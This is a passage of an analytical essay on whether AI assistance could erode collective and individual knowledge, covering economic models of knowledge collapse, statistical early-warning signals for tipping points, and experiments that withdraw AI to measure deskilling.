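Acemoglu and colleagues propose a remedy with two phases. A regulator first suspends all AI advice, so that people go back to learning and X rises above the tipping level. It then allows AI again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that makes people best off in the long run. In the model, the regulator enforces the cap by adding random noise to the recommendations. If X is still high enough when the regulator acts, the suspension is unnecessary. The cap alone would be enough in period four of the example.

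Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the MIT centre's summary of a paper it published, describes a "sweet spot" for AI accuracy. The paper measures how well off people are by the value of their decisions minus the burden of their effort. Modestly accurate AI can improve this balance, but very accurate AI makes it worse, because each further gain in accuracy helps less while the lost general knowledge hurts more.

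In the worked example, the best cap is about 0.25, an eighth of the accuracy available. The long-run balance is then about 0.64, compared with 0.63 if nobody ever used AI. The best cap is therefore hardly better than an outright ban, and with a badly chosen cap, society could lose all of its shared knowledge. Other parameter values would give different results, but nobody knows α and the other parameters accurately enough to find the best cap.

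The proof that this policy is best also depends on averaging welfare over an infinite future. A loss that lasts for a limited number of periods doesn't change that average, so the drop from 62% to 51% in the example has no weight, though the people making decisions in that period would surely notice it.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, think the cap is politically infeasible because no developer wants to make its own product worse, and countries that lead in AI have little interest in an agreement that limits it. They accept that individual professions could set their own limits, since several already restrict the form that professional advice can take. Their objection to the cap seems strong, because making medical advice deliberately less accurate would harm identifiable patients now to protect knowledge that other people may need later.

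The other remedy in the model is to raise I by pooling what people learn more effectively, as a gardening club might do on a small scale by publishing its members' notes. Raising I always makes people better off, raises the healthy level of X, and lowers the tipping level. But the returns diminish sharply. In very large communities, the critical accuracy rises only with the logarithm of I, so with α at 1.2, tolerating one more unit of AI accuracy takes roughly twelve times as much pooling. Better pooling would help for a while, but it could not keep up with rapidly improving AI for long.

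AI could pool some of people's knowledge itself, but this has its own risks. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across different environments. Separate systems trained on local or specialised data do improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

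### Is tailored advice useless to someone who knows nothing?

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge has no value without general knowledge. They give the example of a doctor who observes a patient's symptoms but can't treat the disease because the doctor doesn't understand it.

This fits a doctor who has to interpret a finding better than it fits someone who receives a complete instruction. The gardener can water less without knowing anything about tomatoes, and her plants will still recover. If advice has some value by itself, people always have some reason to learn about their own situation, and general knowledge never disappears completely. But very little of it may remain. In the worked example, shifting a tenth of the weight to context-specific knowledge alone would leave X at about 0.002 instead of zero.

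The assumption matters more for how much damage a collapse would do. In the paper, people whose general knowledge has vanished make worthless decisions even with excellent advice. If good instructions work for people who don't understand them, losing that knowledge might do little damage as long as the instructions stay good. People would then depend entirely on AI being right and would have no way to tell when it wasn't. This dependence is still an epistemic harm on the definition used here, but it might not show up in the quality of decisions for a very long time.

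### Who else produces general knowledge?

Everyone in the model is the same age, lives for one period and learns only to improve their own decisions. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out the people who do most to preserve knowledge. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) She cites the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who found that roughly a third of adult women in every human population studied are past childbearing age and still economically productive. Grandmothers work to benefit their dependants, and senior professionals may similarly teach apprentices or write textbooks for the sake of the profession or their reputation, motives that good AI advice doesn't remove. Robbins points out that if such people add even a little to general knowledge, X can no longer settle at zero.

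She is right about the mathematics, but the benefit depends on how much these people contribute. Suppose in the worked example they keep adding a twentieth of what the whole community used to add, whatever AI does. X then settles at 0.70, and decisions succeed 55% of the time, well below the original 69%. If they add a fifth, X settles at about 1.3 and decisions succeed 68% of the time, with far less effort from everyone else. A fairly small group of dedicated teachers and researchers could therefore make up for most of the loss.

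But senior experts start out as juniors. If juniors stop learning because AI does their work, a field will run out of senior experts a generation later. Robbins's argument supports protecting the people who maintain a field's knowledge, but it doesn't justify assuming that they will always be there.

AI may also produce general knowledge itself. The basic model assumes that it doesn't, and Kallel and El Louadi consider this the model's most vulnerable assumption. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predicted protein structures are available to all biologists. AI may also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a doctor's notes on a hard case into a publishable report.

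Acemoglu and colleagues relax the assumption in two extensions of their model. When AI adds its own discoveries to general knowledge, that knowledge always stays above zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. When more accurate AI also improves pooling, general knowledge still shrinks towards zero in the long run unless pooling improves fast enough. These results only partly answer the objection, because the rate of AI discovery stays fixed in them while the advice improves, and in practice the two might improve together.

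In the worked example, effort falls by over 99%. To make up for that by helping people share what they learn, AI would have to make each remaining hour of learning yield almost 200 times as much general knowledge as before, which is hard to believe. If effort had only halved, each hour would need to yield twice as much, and a tool that drafts the report might well achieve that.

### The number nobody has measured

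How far effort falls depends mainly on its elasticity. With an elasticity of 1 instead of 5 and everything else unchanged, the same AI adviser reduces effort by about half. X declines from 3.3 to 2.6 and stays there, and in the long run decisions succeed 85% of the time, compared with 83% before. So the same equations predict either a collapse or a mild improvement, depending on a number the paper doesn't estimate. Kallel and El Louadi call this elasticity the "unmeasured linchpin" of the model and expect it to vary a lot between fields. Lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, while people who learn something only to get a task done may stop as soon as AI does it for them.

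One proposal is to compare how much people contribute to shared repositories and documentation before and after AI adoption, using firms or regions that adopt it at different times. Researchers would count people who stop contributing separately from those who contribute less, on the view that stopping matters more for a collapse. A decline could also mean that people now reason in private chats or internal wikis instead of in public, so researchers would need data from several places. Falling activity on public forums such as Stack Overflow fits a model of knowledge collapse, but it doesn't show whether people are learning less or just sharing less.

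Using such a study to test the model is also complicated because Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI's accuracy, whereas the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to its reward. A study of how people react to a new AI tool would measure the first response, and researchers would still have to work out how far the tool had reduced the reward. They would also need results over many years, because habits and professional norms may change slowly.

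Some of the pair's other objections are weaker. They note that people have often wrongly predicted cognitive decline, going back to Socrates's warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make learners forgetful. But writing and printing made it much easier to pool knowledge, so in the model's terms they raised I. A private answer from a chatbot does not obviously do that. They also object that the model counts losses of existing knowledge but not new kinds of competence, such as skill in working with AI. This is fair, though checking a machine's diagnosis well presumably requires knowing a lot of medicine.

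They also list observations that would count against the model. For example, general knowledge might grow if people used the time AI saved them to do harder work and share it. Another test is whether AI's advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. The result would be worth knowing, but it can't refute the basic model, which treats AI's accuracy as fixed and predicts only that people's decisions will get worse.

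### A model in which better AI helps

*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) models a shared archive, such as Wikipedia or a collection of research papers, that people and AI both add to and learn from. The model tracks five quantities over time: the archive's size, its quality, the AI's skill, people's skill, and the number of questions people ask the AI. A "gate", representing editors or peer reviewers, controls how much AI material enters the archive.

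In this model, the AI's accuracy equals its skill multiplied by the quality of the archive. Bad material in the archive therefore leads to worse answers, and if the gate is lax, those answers enter the archive and degrade it further. People who learn from a poor archive also become less skilled and contribute less. With other settings, the same equations produce healthy growth, or oscillations that never settle.

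The two models differ on what makes AI dangerous. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the danger is advice so good that people stop learning. In Nettasinghe and Zhao's model, people learn from AI answers, and they learn more when the answers are more accurate. The danger there is AI that is less accurate than the archive it adds to. Under their model, it would therefore make sense to tighten the gate and leave personal advice alone, but capping accuracy would be counterproductive.

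The early signs would also differ. On the first view, a monitor should watch how much effort people put into learning, even while AI's answers are excellent. On the second, it should watch how much AI material enters the archive and how accurate that material is. Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted their model to Wikipedia separately for the years before and after ChatGPT, and found more AI additions and fewer human ones in the later period. Their model has been compared with more data than the MIT model has, but a model with five equations and many adjustable parameters can fit a short history even if it is wrong about the causes. It also doesn't explain why someone with a good answer would bother to study, which is the central question in the MIT model. A monitor should watch both signs, since people could stop learning while the archive fills with errors.

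### How much agreement between models is worth

Several other models from 2026 also contain thresholds. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) links people's capability to how much they delegate, and concludes that decline becomes irreversible past a critical point. It leaves the measurement of its two key rates to future randomised trials. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), AI changes how reasoning ability and acquired knowledge support each other. Depending on the model's settings, the healthy state disappears or both rise and fall in cycles. Jolakoski and colleagues say that irreversible decline caused by AI is still a hypothesis.

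Each of these papers assumes a feedback loop, and a strong enough loop often produces a threshold, so they are not independent evidence of a point of no return. Together they show that one follows easily from plausible assumptions, and that those assumptions need measuring.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) models people choosing between working with AI and working alone. As skills erode, more people choose AI, which erodes skills further, and a whole population can become locked in to it. But people who keep working alone also keep their skills, which weakens this loop, so the population may instead divide into a skilled minority and a dependent majority. The national average of unaided performance could fall by the same amount in both cases, so a survey would also need to report the spread to show whether there were still enough skilled people to teach the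 others.

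## Can statistics warn that a tipping point is near?

Nobody can work out from these models how close a society is to a tipping point, because nobody has measured the quantities they depend on. Ecologists have a similar problem with lakes, which can suddenly turn from clear to murky at a level of pollution that nobody knew beforehand, so they have looked for a warning that doesn't require a detailed model of the lake. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the leading candidate, critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small shocks as it nears certain kinds of tipping point. If shared knowledge behaves the same way, officials could watch for slower recovery without knowing people's elasticity of effort.

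### Why recovery slows

Suppose volunteers on a home-repair forum post about 1,000 answers a week, and a public holiday cuts that to 900. On a healthy forum, the regulars come back and the gap closes within a few weeks. But a shortage of answers also drives away some readers, a few of whom would have become contributors. The closer this loss of contributors comes to offsetting the return of the regulars, the longer the gap lasts. At the tipping point, the loss fully offsets the return, and a small gap doesn't close.

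If x is the gap between this week's answers and the usual number, then

next x = φx + noise

Here φ is the share of the gap that remains a week later, and the noise is each week's new disturbance, with a variance of s². Over three weeks, a gap of 100 answers shrinks to 50, 25 and then 12.5 when φ is 0.5, but only to 90, 81 and then 73 when φ is 0.9.

In practice new shocks arrive every week, so nobody can watch a single gap close. Analysts look instead for two side effects. One is rising autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between each reading and the next, which in this equation equals φ. The other is rising variance, because old shocks are still fading when new ones arrive. Multiplying x by φ multiplies its variance by φ², and the noise adds s². Once the variance V has settled, it must therefore satisfy

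V = φ²V + s², which gives V = s²/(1 − φ²)

Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases V from 1.33s² to 5.26s². The weekly count would swing about twice as widely, even though the shocks to the forum were no bigger.

The MIT model of knowledge collapse also produces this signal. With the invented values of the worked example, φ is about 0.35 without AI. It rises to 0.60 with an AI adviser of accuracy 0.46, to 0.87 at accuracy 0.72, and to 0.99 at accuracy 0.81, just short of the critical accuracy. But by the time φ reaches 0.87, general knowledge has fallen from 2.4 to 1.0, so anyone who could measure general knowledge would know something was wrong. If an adviser with an accuracy of 2 arrived all at once, there would be no gradual approach to detect.

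In other models, the level of human capability itself gives less warning. In simulations for *The enrichment paradox*, human capability stays above 0.80 on a scale of 0 to 1 while AI capability is below 0.80, then drops to 0.16 by the time AI capability reaches 0.90. A signal that appeared before such a drop would be very useful if AI capability rose from 0.80 to 0.90 slowly enough for people to notice the signal.

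The signal has appeared before some real transitions. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists added predatory fish to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored an undisturbed neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. These researchers had a known cause of change and an undisturbed comparison, and no one has both for a country's schools.

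### How many readings it takes

An estimate of φ from a short record is very rough. Its standard error is approximately √((1 − φ²)/n), where n is the number of readings. With 25 yearly readings and a true φ of 0.5, the standard error is 0.17, so a rise to 0.7 would be hard to tell from chance. A test held every three years would take 72 years to produce 25 readings. By the same formula, researchers who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.7, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 250 readings from before the rise and 250 from after.

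An online platform can provide 500 weekly readings in less than ten years, but weekly readings only help if the gaps close within weeks. Suppose a dip in a profession's skill takes a year to halve. Each week's reading then mostly repeats the last one, and 25 years of weekly readings would cut the error in the yearly φ only from 0.17 to about 0.12, despite providing 52 times as many numbers as yearly ones. The length of the record relative to the recovery time matters more than the frequency of readings. Platform data might therefore suffice for the forum's activity, but probably not for the skills of the people who have stopped using it.

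In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings measured how often the usual statistics fail. They fitted a model of a stable system and a model of a system nearing a threshold to each of three records. They then simulated 500 series from each model and checked whether a warning statistic could tell the two groups apart. The table gives the share of approaching collapses that two methods caught when the researchers allowed false alarms in 5% of stable systems.

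| Record | Readings | Caught by rising variance | Caught by comparing fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Simulated animal population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance was useless as a warning sign because it triggered an alarm about as often in safe systems as in those heading for collapse. Comparing fitted models worked far better, but it requires roughly the right equation for the threshold. The test conditions were also favourable, since the simulated collapses were exactly the kind the theory describes.

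Analysts can catch more collapses by accepting more false alarms. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* found that a loose cut-off gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but more than half were false alarms. A stricter cut-off reduced false alarms to about 10% and still caught up to 65% of the collapses.

### Collapses without the signal, and the signal without a collapse

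Even with more data, some collapses would come without a statistical warning. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) collects cases in which a system collapses without slowing down first. In one model of a hunted population, variance falls as the population nears extinction. A large outside shock can also push a healthy system past its tipping point, and no statistic about the system's past would predict the shock. An employer's replacement of its entire training scheme with AI in one month would be a shock of this kind.

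Slowing may also occur in a part of the system that nobody measures. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of adult fish, young fish and predators in which the signal appeared only in the number of young fish. Similarly, trainees' skills in a profession could become fragile while their seniors' stayed steady, and averages across the whole profession might not show it. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) warns against treating a missing signal as proof that a system is safe.

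Even a genuine signal may come late. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) studied slow systems that tip and then cause faster ones to tip. Warning signs typically appear in the faster system only while the slow one is tipping, even if pressure on the slow one has been building for much longer. If companies resisted AI for years and then all adopted it within two, records of their workers' skills might show nothing unusual until those two years, leaving very little time to respond.

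False alarms also have several causes. Boettiger and colleagues point out that variance and autocorrelation can rise during a smooth change with no threshold. This matters for shared knowledge because the MIT model has no tipping point to warn about when the elasticity of effort is low. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of systems that always show warning signals and never undergo a critical transition.

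*Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) proves that a stable system can produce all the standard signals of an approaching tipping point when influence runs mostly in one direction. For instance, textbook authors influence teachers and teachers influence pupils, with much less influence going back up. A small mistake in a textbook could then spread and grow on its way to the pupils before anyone corrected it. Measurements taken from the pupils would show large, lasting swings, even though the errors always die out in the end. Education and research are organised in much this way, so this would be a serious alternative explanation to rule out if the signals appeared there.

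### The prosecutor's fallacy

Collecting past collapses and checking whether a warning signal came first is a flawed way to test the signal, as Boettiger and Hastings explain in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). The fallacy is named after court cases such as one in California, in which prosecutors argued that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching a witness's description. The jury convicted a man who matched. But in a city of millions several people might match, so a match did not make him almost certainly guilty. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968.

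Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that were under no growing pressure. Occasionally one died out by chance, and they examined 266 of these. Many showed rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, more strongly than populations from the same simulation that survived. This happens because a stable population can die out by chance only if several random losses come in quick succession. Such a run looks like slow recovery, even though the population still tends strongly to return to its normal size.

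Someone could make the same mistake when studying AI's effect on knowledge. Suppose they collected ten online communities that died after ChatGPT appeared and found that activity had become erratic in eight of them. This would be weak evidence that erratic activity warns of collapse unless they also knew how many surviving communities had become erratic and how many of the ten had died by chance. Experiments with many copies of the same system avoid this problem because researchers can count every outcome.

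### Ten beehives

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested the signal on honey bees, under better conditions than any researcher studying human knowledge is likely to have. Colonies infested with Varroa mites can collapse within a year or two. Bees keep their hive at around 35°C in summer, so its temperature roughly indicates their health, and a probe can record it cheaply.

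The team first checked that a signal was possible in theory. Three published models of bee colonies all had a threshold at which slowing should occur. But in simulations of one model, a year of readings produced no lasting, statistically significant trend, no matter how often the team sampled. The trend took about 1,600 days to become significant, which is too long for a colony that may die within two years.

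They then studied real temperatures, which probes had recorded every 20 minutes in ten hives in northern Italy from August to November 2018. Five of the hives had been treated against mites. Four of the five untreated colonies collapsed, and the other six colonies survived.

Proverbio and colleagues scored each statistic by the chance that it would rank a collapsing colony as more at risk than a surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the 20-minute readings, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. With daily averages, they scored 0.32 and 0.48. A fall in average temperature did better, at 0.66 and 0.57, but still poorly.

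Proverbio and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for a cut-off fixed in advance, but they list when an alert based on average temperature would have sounded in each hive. Even with a cut-off chosen afterwards to suit the data, the daily version sounded for all six surviving colonies and only two of the four that collapsed. The 20-minute version sounded for all ten colonies. In the healthy hives, alerts tended to come closer to the usual autumn drop in temperature, so their timing may carry some information. The researchers also think an unreliable alert could be useful if it came a month early and prompted a cheap precaution.

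Ten hives are too few to show how well any of these statistics works. Mites and collapse also coincided almost perfectly, so even a high score might have meant only that temperature reveals mites. Still, the standard signals failed even though the researchers had thousands of readings per hive, a known cause and models with a threshold. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) also reports disappointing results for lakes.

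### Has anyone seen it in knowledge or cognition?

Nobody appears to have shown critical slowing down before a loss of knowledge or skill, in individuals or in a society. The closest studies of the mind are about other kinds of change. *Pupil size predicts exploration through critical slowing in prefrontal dynamics* looks for slowing in the moments before a decision to try something new. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* found tentative support for a link between slowing and large changes in psychiatric symptoms, but its results were inconclusive.

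Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, had more success tracking the level of a feeling, a simpler measure than how slowly it recovers from disturbances. In their study, 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants reported how they felt five times a day for four months, giving about 500 readings per person. Restlessness rose in 68.3% of those whose symptoms came back and in 26.3% of those whose symptoms did not. As with the bees, tracking the level worked better than the theory might suggest.

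A fair test of whether warning signals work for knowledge would need many similar communities, including some that AI had hardly affected and some that did not collapse. Researchers would have to define collapse beforehand, for example as a year in which a forum's regulars post less than a tenth of what they posted before ChatGPT. They would choose the alarm level using half of the communities and test it on the rest. The signal would also have to predict collapse better than a simple falling average does, and early enough for someone to act.

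The choice of measure would also matter, because AI assistance could mask the problem in a record of output. Weekly counts of unaided contributions would be better, and regular tests of unaided performance would be better still.

Data from many communities could partly make up for short records. Ecologists sometimes take one reading from each of many connected places and measure the variance between them. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) shows that on an irregular network this variance mixes permanent differences between places with the fluctuations that provide the warning. For example, a cookery forum may always be busier than a clock-repair forum. Subtracting each forum's pre-AI baseline helps, but only if somebody recorded it.

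Researchers could also directly measure how quickly forum activity returns to normal after a disturbance. If a popular chatbot went down for two days, people would presumably take their questions back to the forums, and activity would temporarily rise. Near a tipping point, both rises and falls fade slowly, so extra activity that lasted unusually long would be a bad sign, even though the forum's owners would probably see it as good news.

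Such a test also needs some of the communities to collapse. Forums collapse fairly often, with little harm to most people, so they are a reasonable place to start. No one could responsibly let dozens of hospitals lose their diagnostic skills to find out whether the variance rises first. For hospitals and schools, it is a better use of the money to measure unaided performance directly.

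## How soon do experiments detect a loss of ability in individuals?

The most direct way to measure unaided performance is a withdrawal experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then remove the AI and give everyone the same test. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so any difference in scores larger than chance would produce comes from what happened between assignment and the test.

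A test taken with AI measures the person and the AI together. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates the quality of the work someone produces with help from the change in what they can do alone between an early test and a later one. The first can rise while the second falls. Fan describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of the students a chatbot based on GPT-4 for maths practice. These students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided.

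### Three trials that took the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a drop in unaided performance after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. The first trial asked 354 people in the United States to solve 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had already been given each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. Since their pay was fixed and wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

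The second trial repeated the first with 667 people and added a short unaided pretest. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared at the same point. In the third trial, 201 people answered five reading comprehension questions with or without AI, then three unaided.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved unaided, AI group | Solved unaided, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
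|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second trial.

The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could meet that requirement by copying answers. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If all 49 had stayed in and scored zero on the final test, both groups would have averaged about 55%. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that the first trial is weak evidence by itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and in the second trial they used the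 pretest to decide whom to exclude, which removed 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The gap in that trial was 6 points, which is the best estimate for fractions.

In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used the AI. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, similar to the control group.

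People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so we can't conclude from these results that hints are safe and answers are harmful. Those who ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group, even though neither group had used AI. Presumably, people who ignore an available answer tend to do better anyway. Self-selection could also explain the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. All these groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was only three easy problems, a crude measure of ability.

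### Lost ability, lost motivation or contrast?

The gap between the groups is more likely to come from the control group's extra practice than from the AI group forgetting how to multiply fractions in ten minutes. The control group had just worked through a dozen problems by themselves, and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the final problems in both fraction trials was identical to one from the practice round. Part of the gap may therefore reflect improvement in the control group. In that case, the AI group missed a small chance to improve, which is closer to failing to acquire a skill than to deskilling. The answer-seekers did score 11 points lower than on their own pretest, but the pretest had only one-step problems and two of the three final problems were harder.

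Motivation seems to matter too. In the reading trial, the AI group got about 83% of the questions they attempted right, compared with 90% for the control group. That is a gap of 7 points, instead of 13 across all questions. If people who skipped questions would have been as accurate as those who tried them, skipping accounts for 30% to 45% of the gap, depending on the trial, and mistakes account for the rest. But people are more likely to skip questions they can't answer, so skipping doesn't only reflect a lack of effort. A cheap way to separate effort from ability would be to pay a bonus for correct answers on the final problems. If the bonus closed the gap, the AI group had not lost the ability.

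There may also be a contrast effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone afterwards feels harder. The control group also lost a sidebar, but this does not rule out a contrast effect, because the sidebar only repeated solutions they had already seen and losing it was no great disappointment.

A contrast effect might be gone by the next morning, or it might return whenever the person works without AI. These trials can't show which, because everyone took the final test immediately. The South China Morning Post's *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026) reported that AI reduced people's performance "in the long run", but Liu and colleagues did not measure long-run performance.

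### The MIT essay study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) followed far fewer people for longer. According to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*, the 54 participants were mostly students at universities around Boston. They wrote three essays over four months, with 20 minutes for each. A third of them used GPT-4o, a third used a search engine, and a third had no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which former chatbot users wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used the chatbot.

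The chatbot users were worst at quoting their own essays, felt the least ownership of them, and had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. Those who later wrote unaided did not fully return to normal. Kosmyna and colleagues call this "cognitive debt".

The fourth session is the only one that tests people after AI is withdrawn, and it is also the weakest. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study needed about 159 participants. They also point out that the fourth session reused essay topics, so familiarity could have affected the results, and that the original paper contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in that session. In the brain data, having fewer significant connections doesn't show that a group's brains were less active overall, because the paper counts a connection as significant if it was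 stronger in one group than in another.

The result on quoting is also less worrying than it sounds. Someone who pastes in a sentence from a chatbot never had to compose it, so failing to recall it is not a sign of a worse memory. Search-engine users quoted their essays about as well as people with no tools, which Stanković and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that delegating more to a tool always does more cognitive harm. Kosmyna herself told Scientific American that the study can't show whether habitual chatbot use changes thinking in the long term.

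EEG seems an expensive and indirect way to monitor loss of ability. If the worry is that people will write worse without AI, researchers can ask them to write essays without it and have markers grade the essays without knowing who wrote them.

### What happens when people are trying to learn

Most people in these studies could already do what the researchers asked. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) instead tested whether AI stops people from learning something new. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks and scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the control group had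 run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

Tamkin works for Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot and would not obviously benefit from this result. Among the AI users, four who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, and seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach.

The programmers took their quiz immediately, but Fan describes two trials with delayed tests. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. In Contractor and Reyes's trial of 211 students, access to an assistant instead raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mainly among students who asked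 for explanations.

The design of the tool may explain some of this disagreement. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of their chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions. Students who used it did 127% better in practice than those without AI, and had no detectable deficit on the exam. Bastani and colleagues assigned the version at random, so their evidence for hints is better than that of Liu and colleagues. In a trial of 968 adults by Kumar and colleagues, people who practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them improved by almost a standard deviation. This may have worked because they did the practising themselves.

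Making people do all the thinking doesn't always help, though. Alsaiari and colleagues found that the odds of revising their work were about three times as high for students who received direct advice as for those who were only prompted to reflect. Several AI companies now offer learning modes built on hints and guided questions, but by mid-2026 Fan had found no public evaluation of whether any of them helps people learn.

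The evidence is still thin. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet a minimum standard of statistical power. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) says it is too early for an overall verdict on AI and learning, because researchers use very different methods and striking results are more likely to get published. But well-run trials have already found both harm and benefit, so "AI harms learning" is too simple.

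### Are basic abilities at risk?

All these trials test particular skills. Some people fear that AI will also weaken more basic abilities, such as attention, working memory and reasoning. The psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think these abilities are hard to change. Their review cites research on cognitive training, in which people get better at the tasks they practise but not at much else. If weeks of deliberate practice barely improve someone's working memory, handing a few tasks to a chatbot may not weaken it much either. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) summarises the review's conclusion that AI can erode specific learned skills, but these basic abilities are probably more resilient.

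This argument is plausible, but people already use attention and working memory all day, so extra training might add little even if using them much less would do damage. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. People who get lost easily may also rely on navigation more, and spatial memory is only one ability, so the study is weak evidence against the psychologists' view. But nobody has yet studied people who have used chatbots heavily for ten years.

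Even if Cash and colleagues are right, people could still suffer serious epistemic harm. Someone can have an excellent working memory and no idea how to judge a medical trial, because that takes knowledge and practice. A monitor that relied on intelligence tests might therefore miss a loss of the skills people need to check information from AI. Monitors should test those skills directly, and include a brief working-memory task in case Cash and colleagues are wrong.

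Persistence may fall between a skill and a basic ability. Liu and colleagues measured skipping only on the kind of task people had just done with AI. If people also gave up sooner on unrelated tasks, one habit of delegation could affect their learning in many subjects. Researchers could check whether persistence drops on unrelated tasks by giving people a reading test after the fraction problems.

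### Four measurements worth keeping

The main indicator is how well people score without AI, but it is reliable only if someone supervises the test. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and then 25% of participants used AI after being told not to, even though the second group had received explicit warnings. Fan describes data from an online learning platform where, after ChatGPT's release, students' scores fell on supervised tests of what they had retained but rose on unsupervised ones, so the unsupervised scores alone would have wrongly suggested improvement.

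Skip rate might change earlier, since people may stop trying before they forget how to do something, but it is also noisier. Researchers would need about 1,050 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point difference in skipping from the second fraction trial, compared with about 500 for the 6-point difference in problems solved.

Measuring what people retain after a delay takes longer, but it keeps their annoyance at having just lost the AI from affecting the results. A test after a week would already be much more informative than one after a minute.

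The last indicator is how accurately people assess themselves. Researchers would ask people to predict their scores before the unaided test. If the predictions stayed high while the scores fell, that would be a sign of masking. People often misjudge how much they rely on AI, but not always, since the programmers who used AI did report learning less than the control group.

### A panel to test whether small losses add up

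None of these trials shows whether a loss of a few points after one session becomes a large loss after two years. To find out, researchers need to test the same people repeatedly. Fan proposes a panel study that links records of students' AI use, with their consent, to independent tests of retention and of how well they handle new problems.

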